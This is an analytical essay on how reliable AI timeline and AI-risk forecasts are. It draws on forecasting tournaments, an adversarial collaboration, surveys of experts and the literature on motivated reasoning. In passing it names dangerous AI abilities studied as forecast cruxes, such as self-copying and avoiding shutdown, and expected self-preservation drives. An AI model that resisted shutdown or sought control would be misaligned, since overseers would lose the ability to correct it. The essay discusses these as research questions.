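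The same problem affects early AI research's reputation for wild optimism. All six pre-1980 predictions in the database gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger survey from the early period was not unusually optimistic. The statements people remember may have come from the most hopeful researchers.

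Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The predicted dates were spread over the years after each prediction in much the same way as those of newer predictions, and they suspected that the newer ones contained the same mistakes. They may have been right, but human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction that had come due by then was necessarily too early. A forecast of AI in 2100 can't turn out to be too late until AI arrives. The database therefore shows that some people predicted AI much too soon, but not how many predicted it too late.

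Yudkowsky once made a prediction of this type, giving a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. In 2008 he called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers. Most forecasters still place AGI in the future, so he would probably have been wrong. But even a well-calibrated person gets about one in ten of their 90% forecasts wrong, so one miss would have told us little. It is more damaging that, 17 years before the range ended, he could already find no basis for making it so narrow.

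### Experts who said it couldn't happen

Experts have also been wrong in the other direction. When the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a fission chain reaction could be used in a weapon, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" Yudkowsky cites this as an example of a great physicist who thought a real danger too remote to investigate. In a fuller version, reportedly from Szilard's own recollections, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi answered ten per cent. Rabi objected that this was not remote if they might die of it.

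If that version is accurate, Fermi's probability may have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. His mistake was to treat 10% as small enough to dismiss. Likewise, a critic who calls AI catastrophe unlikely and a believer who is alarmed by it might have the same probability in mind.

Other denials were plainly wrong. Lord Kelvin used several independent calculations to argue that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. His calculations were careful but relied on an incomplete understanding of the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a plane larger than the Boeing 247, which carried ten people.

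Lists of such mistakes are as one-sided as lists of failed predictions. People rarely tell stories about experts who correctly said that something wouldn't work. Hindsight also makes the failures look more foolish than they were. Fischhoff (1975) gave students an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and asked how probable each of four outcomes would have seemed beforehand. Four groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred. Each group gave its own outcome a much higher probability than the other groups did.

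Case studies can still show that experts are too confident, even if they don't show which way experts usually err. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong and two colleagues, examined five well-known claims about AI. The claims included hopeful ones, such as the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and sceptical ones, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI research. The paper found general overconfidence and recommended more uncertainty in predictions of every type.

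A fair test of which way forecasters err has to collect forecasts before the outcomes are known and count all of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for politics and economics in *Expert Political Judgment*, mostly with forecasts covering the next one, three or five years. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), the experts struggled to beat either people from other fields or simple extrapolation from past frequencies. They still did better than chance, and reviewers often exaggerated how badly they had performed.

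Tetlock's results favour forecasters who expect things to go on much as before. That habit works well for predicting changes of government and economic growth, but it could lead to large errors about a technology that is changing quickly.

### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The first careful tests of AI forecasts found such errors. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran contests in which people predicted how AI systems would score on benchmarks (sets of test questions). Progress was much faster than most forecasters expected. Two reviews of the contests agree that people underestimated progress but disagree on who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that superforecasters underestimated it by the widest margins, and continued to do so in the second year while machine-learning researchers improved. *The AI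 Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, held from June to October 2022, offers a broader test. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and finally debated them again in merged groups. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar lists 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI risk, so she has probably swapped the two figures.

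The organisers could not reward people for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid. Instead, they paid for persuasive arguments and for accuracy on questions that would soon have an answer. For questions about dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the other participants' answers and earn more if those predictions are right.

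By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred, and each group's median forecast for two climate technologies. The benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension, respectively.

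| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH | Higher than expected | 9.3% chance | 21.4% chance |
| Best AI score on MMLU | Higher than expected | 7.2% chance | 25% chance |
| Best AI score on QuALITY | Higher than expected | 20.1% chance | 43.5% chance |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
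| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

Superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about green technology. A general tendency to overrate or underrate technology would have produced errors in the same direction for both. The participants may instead have expected each technology to improve at an ordinary pace, when AI improved much faster than that and green technology much more slowly.

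The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in every row, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Enthusiasm for their own subjects could explain both results, as could a general willingness to predict large changes. Their better performance on AI is therefore some evidence that they understood it better, but weaker evidence than if they had also foreseen the slow progress of climate technology.

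The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The little earlier evidence is consistent with this. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such studies, found surprisingly few of them, and in the best one forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Both of the tournament's groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

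Yet individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

This result weakens the case for rejecting a forecast just because it extrapolates. But the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have predicted AI's benchmark scores poorly. Trends are also easier to extend for two or three years than for twenty, and METR's comparison of models showed that the choice of trend can move the forecast date of AGI by decades.

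The superforecasters' doubts about AI were understandable in 2022. Peter McCluskey, the participant quoted by Astral Codex Ten, says that many of them thought recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. People who got their information from headlines would have seen 75 years of overpromising about AI, with success always about 30 years away. McCluskey believes the AI industry had quickly switched from overstating its progress to understating it, which he says is unusual for an industry. Todd's later comparison of forecasts with results supports him. McCluskey also doubts the specialists' expertise, since he met nobody in the tournament with substantial knowledge of machine learning.

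### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

These scores show forecasters underestimating AI progress, but those with the earliest dates have overestimated it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was detailed enough for its authors to check its predictions for 2025 against events. They found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, also pushed back his median date for AGI during 2025, from 2031 in April to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, according to a post on how the group's forecasts have changed. The July revision followed corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The November revision followed early results from a new model. In 2026 he and his colleagues moved their dates much earlier.

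These changes do not by themselves indicate bias. An unbiased forecaster should be surprised in both directions, so we would hope to see forecasts move later at some times and earlier at others. A long run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious, because the forecaster could have predicted the next one. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland puts Daniel Kokotajlo's 2018 median for AGI at about 2070. By April 2026, Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder, a slightly earlier milestone, in mid-2028. He is now one of the forecasters whom sceptics most often accuse of expecting AGI too soon, but unless his current view is badly wrong, he spent several years expecting it much too late.

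So the records show no single direction in which technology forecasters err. The 2022 tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, while *AI 2027* overestimated AI progress in its first year. A reader who wants to correct a forecast for bias therefore needs to know who made it. Raising a typical superforecaster's predictions of benchmark scores would be reasonable, but raising the AI Futures Project's predictions for 2025 would have made them worse.

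Forecasters' errors also depend on what they were forecasting. Most of the evidence that people underestimate AI comes from benchmarks, which measure short, well-defined tasks and on which companies work hard to improve their scores. Forecasters were roughly right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The forecasts scored so far are consistent with taking the benchmark results as a reason to expect economic transformation sooner, or taking the absence of large economic effects as a reason to think that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do.

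### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The tournament's organisers also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-range risk to trust. The median specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap was wider in a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together people from the two extremes, at 20% against 0.12%.

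Since the specialists did better on the AI questions, it is tempting to trust their higher estimates of the risk. The likelihood ratio shows how strong this evidence is. It is how much more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. For the Olympiad result, the specialists' forecast does better than the superforecasters' by

8.6% ÷ 2.3% ≈ 3.7.

The ratios for the three benchmarks are between 2.2 and 3.5. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but this is valid only if the results are independent. They probably share one cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of AI systems in general, so the combined evidence may be little stronger than a single result.

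Even a ratio of 65 would apply only to forecasts of AI's progress. A person could be right about the Olympiad and wrong about whether advanced AI would try to harm anyone, or whether it would succeed. Astral Codex Ten reports that the groups' forecasts of benchmark scores for 2030 differed little or not at all, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight. Their disagreement about extinction must have come mostly from something other than their expectations of AI's progress.

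When both groups assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median was still only 1%, while the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. If benchmark results convinced everyone that AGI was coming, both groups would have reason to raise their estimates, but they would still disagree by a factor of six.

The institute also looked for a direct link between accuracy and estimates of risk. It ranked participants by their scores on the 38 questions and compared their views on several long-term dangers. All the correlations were close to zero, meaning that the most accurate participants were about as worried as the least accurate ones.

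We shouldn't read too much into this result. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on anyone's score, and it would hide a weak connection between forecasting accuracy and worry about AI. The scores also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so someone with an unusually good understanding of AI might not stand out. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that good forecasters are less worried about AI, or the claim that they are more worried, but it doesn't rule out either.

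Before the 2025 scoring, sceptics could point to a different pattern, in which people who did well at reciprocal scoring (predicting other people's answers) gave lower estimates of the risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median for extinction by AI was 0.088%. Among specialists in the top fifth, of whom there were only five, it was 0.24%. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the future, this favours the low estimates. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together, so they may have been rewarded for knowing their friends' opinions.

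Waiting for the outcome won't settle the dispute either. If humanity survives until 2100, people who gave a 3% chance of extinction will have given survival a probability of 97%, and people who gave 0.38% will have given it 99.62%. The likelihood ratio is

99.62% ÷ 97% ≈ 1.03.

Humanity's survival would be almost no evidence for the lower estimate, and after an extinction hardly anyone would be left to record that the higher estimate had been more accurate. Benchmark forecasts can be scored within a few years, but they concern only an early part of the argument for catastrophe.

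Some of the questions that come due in 2030 bear more directly on the dispute. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%, so a yes would favour the specialists by nine to one on the arrival of AGI. The answer would not settle how dangerous AGI is. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.0001% and the specialists put it at 0.02%, so survival until then would match both groups' expectations.

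## Who has a motive to believe or disbelieve, and can motivated reasoning be detected?

Almost everyone in the debate about extinction would benefit from one answer or another. A motive distorts a forecast only if it changes how the forecaster weighs the evidence, and that change is much harder to establish than the motive. People may still be tempted to judge forecasters by what they want to believe, because events before 2030 will not settle who is right.

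### What each side stands to gain

AI companies need investors, who will pay more for a share in a technology that will transform the economy than for a share in a useful office tool. The companies therefore have a motive to predict that transformation is near. It is less clear that they gain from predicting catastrophe, because a dangerous product may impress investors but also attract regulators and frighten customers.

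People who study catastrophic risks also depend on funding. Cremer and Kemp (2024) note in *Democratising Risk* that institutions in the field have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, and that its wealthy donors often hold advisory positions. A researcher who decided that the risk was negligible would find it harder to ask for another grant. The work also offers status and a sense of mission. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be the most important people in history. But they would probably die in the catastrophe they predict, which gives them a strong motive to hope they are wrong.

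The same commenter thought superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates. That may be true of superforecasters, but a critic who has publicly ridiculed fears of AI would be embarrassed to start sharing them. Disbelief is also more comfortable, since people who don't expect a catastrophe needn't worry about it or change their plans. AI engineers have a further motive to doubt the danger, because if it is real, their work may be adding to it.

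Optimists may hope to escape death. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve on human nature, expect it to bring much longer lives and perhaps immortality. Anyone who shares that hope has a reason to want advanced AI to arrive soon and turn out well. In published predictions of AI, people don't tend to choose dates just before their own deaths, so the hope doesn't seem to affect forecasts in that way. The hope may also be common among people who warn about AI. Cremer and Kemp trace the study of existential risk to a transhumanist outlook, in which never reaching advanced technology would be a catastrophe.

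Most of these people have motives both to believe and to disbelieve. A safety researcher may want to be proved right about the danger but also want to live. So we can't tell from someone's motives which way their estimate is distorted, or whether it is distorted at all.

### Are warnings of doom marketing?

The best-known accusation of motive is that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. Ball presents AI doom as a story the industry has imposed on everyone else. In his account, the companies are also boasting when they warn about AI, since they imply that their special genius is what makes it so dangerous. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, argues that the warnings conceal reactionary political aims. She asks why the companies refuse to shut down their systems if human extinction is imminent.

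The accusation could mean that people in the industry don't believe their own warnings, or that they do, but the belief spread through the industry because it was good for business. Ball's view is closer to the second, since he thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. Proof that someone is sincere would refute only the first version.

AI companies did not invent the idea of AI catastrophe to sell their products. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made the idea widely discussed, came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies could still have spread the idea because it was useful to them. But when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he said that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". An investor might take this as confirmation that the technology is powerful, but few companies would choose to advertise with warnings like this.

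Coxon also gave up his job, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. People who resign lose a salary and usually any shares that have not yet vested, meaning shares they would have had to stay longer to keep. We can use a likelihood ratio to see how much this tells us. Suppose that one in 50 employees who expected a catastrophe would resign in protest, compared with one in 1,000 who expected nothing of the sort but wanted attention. A resignation would then be 20 times as likely from someone sincere:

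(1 ÷ 50) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000) = 20.

The numbers are invented, but any reasonable guesses would give a ratio well above 1. It would be lower for someone who could expect a book contract or a better job after resigning.

A decision to stay, by contrast, would be almost no evidence of whether an employee expects a catastrophe. On the same numbers, 98% of the employees who expected one would stay, as would 99.9% of the others. Evan Hubinger, for instance, was working at Anthropic when he supported Coxon's warning.

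A company also gives up income when it shelves a finished model because of safety concerns. A company that talked about danger only to attract customers would be reluctant to do that. But the company may have other reasons, such as the model being unreliable, a fear of lawsuits, or a desire for a reputation for caution. A model can also be unsafe to sell without threatening humanity, so a shelved release is weaker evidence that a company fears extinction than a resignation by someone who gives that fear as the reason.

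Personal sacrifices of either kind are evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Such sacrifices also don't rule out motivated reasoning, which usually produces sincere beliefs. They may even create a new motive, because someone who has given up a career over a forecast will find it painful to conclude later that the forecast was wrong.

One possible answer to Wallens's question about shutting down is that a company could think extinction likely and still carry on, if it expected its rivals to do so anyway and believed that its own involvement made the outcome safer. This position is consistent, but it also conveniently lets the company keep its revenue. Critics who suspect motivated reasoning might do better to look for it in this argument than in the company's estimate of the danger.

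### Who becomes an expert

Motives can influence which experts we hear from even if no individual expert reasons badly. People who find the argument for AI catastrophe convincing have a reason to spend their careers on it, while people who find it weak usually work on something else. Suppose 1,000 researchers study the argument and 100 are convinced. If half of those 100 join the field, but only 1% of the other 900 do, the field will have 50 researchers who are convinced and nine who aren't. About 85% of its experts will then accept the argument, although only 10% of the people who studied it were convinced.

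The same selection effect works in the other direction at companies that build AI. Someone who thinks the work could kill everyone is less likely to apply and more likely to leave, so the engineers there will be less worried than a random group of people with the same knowledge. Because people join or leave both groups partly because of their views, agreement within either group is weaker evidence than it looks.

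But experts may also disagree because some know more than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers. The 111 who answered said how well they knew several AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% said they knew that term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

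People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to the main safety considerations than others.

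The survey doesn't establish this. The correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Selection could easily produce a relationship that weak. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the survey. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average response to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers know their field's vocabulary, and they may have joined the field because they were already worried.

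A sceptic could use the same data to make the opposite accusation, that the most worried respondents may be worried because they don't know how AI systems work. Those respondents were slightly less familiar with concepts from ordinary machine learning. Knowing a term is also a crude measure of understanding. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

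Field avoided the selection problem in one part of the survey by randomly assigning each respondent one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the different passages had similar effects. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, but it is weak because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

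### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023 and involved 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of them, and others came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

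The participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
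|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future | 2450 | 2045 |

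The sceptics hardly changed their views after eighty hours of exposure to the arguments, so ignorance of them was probably not the main reason for their doubts. The concerned participants lowered their estimates, but apparently not because the sceptics had persuaded them. Three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

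Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One commenter disagreed, noting that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

Other commenters disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance showed. One argued that an argument must be weak if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records and no particular reason to be biased. Another replied that the institute had chosen these superforecasters for their belief that the risk was low, and that such people are unlikely to change their minds. The first commenter then pointed out that superforecasters had also barely moved in the 2022 tournament, where the institute had not selected them for their scepticism. This is a fair answer, although forecasters in that tournament had much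 less time for each subject. The two studies are good evidence that discussion doesn't close the gap, but they don't show which side is failing to respond to good arguments.

The participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most, usually ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The estimates in a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant differed by 22.7 percentage points. On average, they expected the answer to this question to reduce the difference to about 21.5 points.

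Most other cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned participants would respond to news about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics would respond to lethal new technologies or to demonstrations of AI seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much an informative question might move a sceptic who starts at 1%. If the event has a 20% chance of happening, the sceptic's estimate might rise to 3.37% if it happens and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't:

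0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

Even after the most alarming answer, this sceptic would be far below the concerned group.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. This may reflect conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction was unlikely. The concerned participants thought the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that worldviews like these may influence people's estimates more than explicit arguments do. They also mention motivated reasoning as a possible influence,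 but they could not determine which explanation was right.

### Why a motive is hard to detect

Someone who dismisses unwelcome evidence looks biased. But people who reason perfectly will also respond differently to the same evidence if they started with different beliefs. Imagine that half of all studies of AI risk are reliable and reach the right conclusion, while the other half are worthless and conclude that AI is dangerous half the time, whatever the truth. A new study concludes that AI is dangerous. Someone who already thought this 90% likely should calculate the probability that the study is reliable as

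(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 64%.

Someone who thought it 10% likely should get

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17%.

The believer trusts the study and the sceptic suspects it is worthless, but both have followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities from evidence. Either would be wrong to accuse the other of motivated reasoning.

This is an identification problem, in which two explanations predict the same observations. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual designs for studying such reasoning often fail to establish that motives are the cause. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little (2021) reaches a stronger conclusion about one natural model of motivated belief. Every motivated reasoner in the model has an unmotivated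 counterpart with different starting beliefs who would end up with the same beliefs, whatever evidence the two saw.

A simple version shows why. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a safety researcher, without bias, would start with odds of 1 to 9 on catastrophe, but her wish to feel important multiplies those odds by 9, raising them to 1 to 1. Her colleague has no such wish and also starts at 1 to 1. If both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, both move to odds of 3 to 1, a 75% chance of catastrophe. They would also agree after any other evidence, so we could not tell which of them was biased by watching how they responded to it.

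The problem is as serious for people defending themselves as for their accusers. Showing that an unbiased person could have reached a sceptic's estimate from the same evidence isn't evidence that the sceptic is unbiased, because motivated reasoners can make the same claim. Under Little's result, motivated reasoning may still be common, but we need something other than people's ordinary responses to information to detect it.

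### An experiment that can separate them

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, solved the problem by giving people a message from which an unbiased reasoner would learn nothing about its source. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying the true answer was above or below their number. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and they estimated the probability that it came from the truthful one.

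Since each person considered the true answer equally likely to be above or below the number they gave, they should have expected both sources to say "above" half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore

0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1,

and an unbiased person would trust both messages equally, whatever their politics. In fact, people thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it favoured their own party's position. The effect was larger for stronger partisans, and it appeared again when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants.

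The effect is moderate, but different starting beliefs can't easily explain it, because each message was tailored to its reader's beliefs. The messages also made people's views more extreme, even though they contained no useful information about which source had sent them.

Intelligence doesn't necessarily make this kind of bias worse. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with those an unbiased reasoner would have reached, and found that more analytical thinkers came closer to that standard. Arguing for a position may bias people more. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) changed the order in which people received information about ballot proposals, which shouldn't affect an unbiased reasoner. The order made no difference when people learned which party supported a proposal. But when the researchers assigned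 people to argue for or against one, the assigned side influenced their views more if they knew it before reading the evidence. The gap in support between the two sides was about 12% when people knew their side beforehand and 7% when they learned it afterwards.

Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. The same could be true of people who argue about AI in public, whether they warn of catastrophe or dismiss it.

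Thaler's design can't test beliefs about extinction directly, because the experimenter has to know the true answer to send a truthful message. But it would work for related facts, such as an AI system's score on an unpublished test of dangerous abilities. Safety researchers, company employees and sceptics would each estimate the score and then judge a message saying that it was higher or lower. If sceptics trusted "lower" messages more than "higher" ones, and showed no similar preference on neutral questions, this would be evidence that they wanted AI to be weak. The test would also show which of two conflicting motives had more influence. For example, a safety researcher may want to be right about the danger but also want to live, and these wishes would favour different messages.

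Such a test would need many people. Thaler's estimate of 9 points had a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 0.6 points. If the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration had each answered as many questions as Thaler's participants, a comparison between the two groups of 11 would have had a standard error of about 8 points, nearly as large as the effect itself. Even a clear result would apply only to the facts in the test, and we couldn't use it to work out how much of a 20% estimate of catastrophe came from a motive.

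Another design could test the forecasts more directly. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) told one group a fact and asked for their political views. They asked a second group what their views would be if the same fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari, people responded less to the real fact than to the hypothetical one, especially when the fact was unwelcome.

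The adversarial collaboration completed half of a similar experiment in 2023, when its participants said how they would respond if METR found dangerous abilities. If METR does find them, we can compare the participants' new estimates with what they said, but so much else will have happened by then that a difference would be hard to interpret. A better experiment would give an unpublished result to a large group of experts, telling a random half that it is real and asking the other half to imagine that it is. If the first half changed their estimates less, and did not doubt that the result was genuine, different starting beliefs would be a poor explanation because the halves were chosen at random.

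## When does showing that a believer is biased weaken the belief?

Suppose an experiment showed that a forecaster wants AI to be dangerous and trusts alarming evidence too readily. We would still have to decide what to think about AI. That bias can matter a great deal to one reader and hardly at all to another, so it is too simple to treat the discovery as a refutation of the forecast, as some people would, or as irrelevant, as others would.

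### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

The writer C. S. Lewis thought that showing a believer is biased is irrelevant to whether the belief is true. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, he compares testing a belief to checking someone else's sum. You can only find out whether the answer is right by working through the sum yourself, and speculating about what the other person hoped for won't help. If the answer is wrong, you can then ask what caused the mistake. Lewis complained that modern critics assume the mistake and go straight to its cause, a habit he called Bulverism.

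Bulverism is named after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In the story that Worldview Bulletin quotes, Bulver was five when his father maintained that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver realised that he need never refute anyone again. A reader commenting on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) adds Lewis's diagnosis that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist tries to show that his opponents have only causes, while his own side has reasons.

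Bulverism is one form of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by how someone came to believe it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, cites the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. The diagnosis may be correct, but anyone who wants to reject Marx's views still has to find a flaw in his reasons for them. Likewise, a critic who says that someone predicts AGI in 2027 because he grew up on science fiction, or a believer who says that a sceptic is afraid of losing status, has not yet said anything about AI itself.

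Lewis's advice works well for sums and triangles, which almost anyone can check, but few readers can check a claim about what an AI company's unreleased systems will be able to do next year. Even when the arguments are public, some readers can't trust their own judgment of them. Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes reading arguments about ancient history that all seemed practically proven, although at least some of them had to be wrong. Its author couldn't tell which were wrong by checking them himself. He concluded that he was gullible on the subject and chose to believe professors of archaeology over people who write books about Venus being a comet. A reader in that position has to rely on other people, and so has good reason to ask whether they are biased.

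### When the origin of a belief matters

Kahane thinks that a belief's origins sometimes affect whether it is justified. All beliefs have causes, so merely having a cause doesn't weaken a belief. But if someone decided what to believe by flipping a coin, the belief would be unjustified, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls such a process "off track". Most off-track processes are less random than a coin. For example, a doting mother may find whatever her son does admirable, and would do so even if he did the opposite. Once she notices this, she should stop relying on her opinion of him.

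A debunking argument therefore has to show that an off-track process explains the belief. By Kahane's demanding standard, that process must leave no room for one that does track the truth. Finding an off-track cause is not enough, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. That is no reason to doubt relativity, because his limited musical talent only helped bring him to the subject.

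People can also form a belief for a bad reason and later find good reasons that sustain it. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the influence that produced the belief also shapes the reasons offered for it. So if old stories about intelligent machines first made Geoffrey Hinton worry about AI, a critic like Philip Ball would also need to show that nothing Hinton learned in decades of research sustains the worry now.

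Kahane thinks the origins of a belief matter most when people run out of reasons and rely on intuition. He is writing about ethics, but something similar happens in forecasting. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study started from different assumptions about how the world changes, and both could cite history in support. But someone whose starting probability is only a feeling has no other support for it if the feeling turns out not to track the truth. Kahane notes that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute, and here they could undermine a sceptic's feeling as easily as a believer's.

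Nietzsche thought that belief in God falls away once we know how it originated. Kahane holds that even a successful debunking argument removes only the justification for a belief, and at most makes the opposite claim better supported by comparison.

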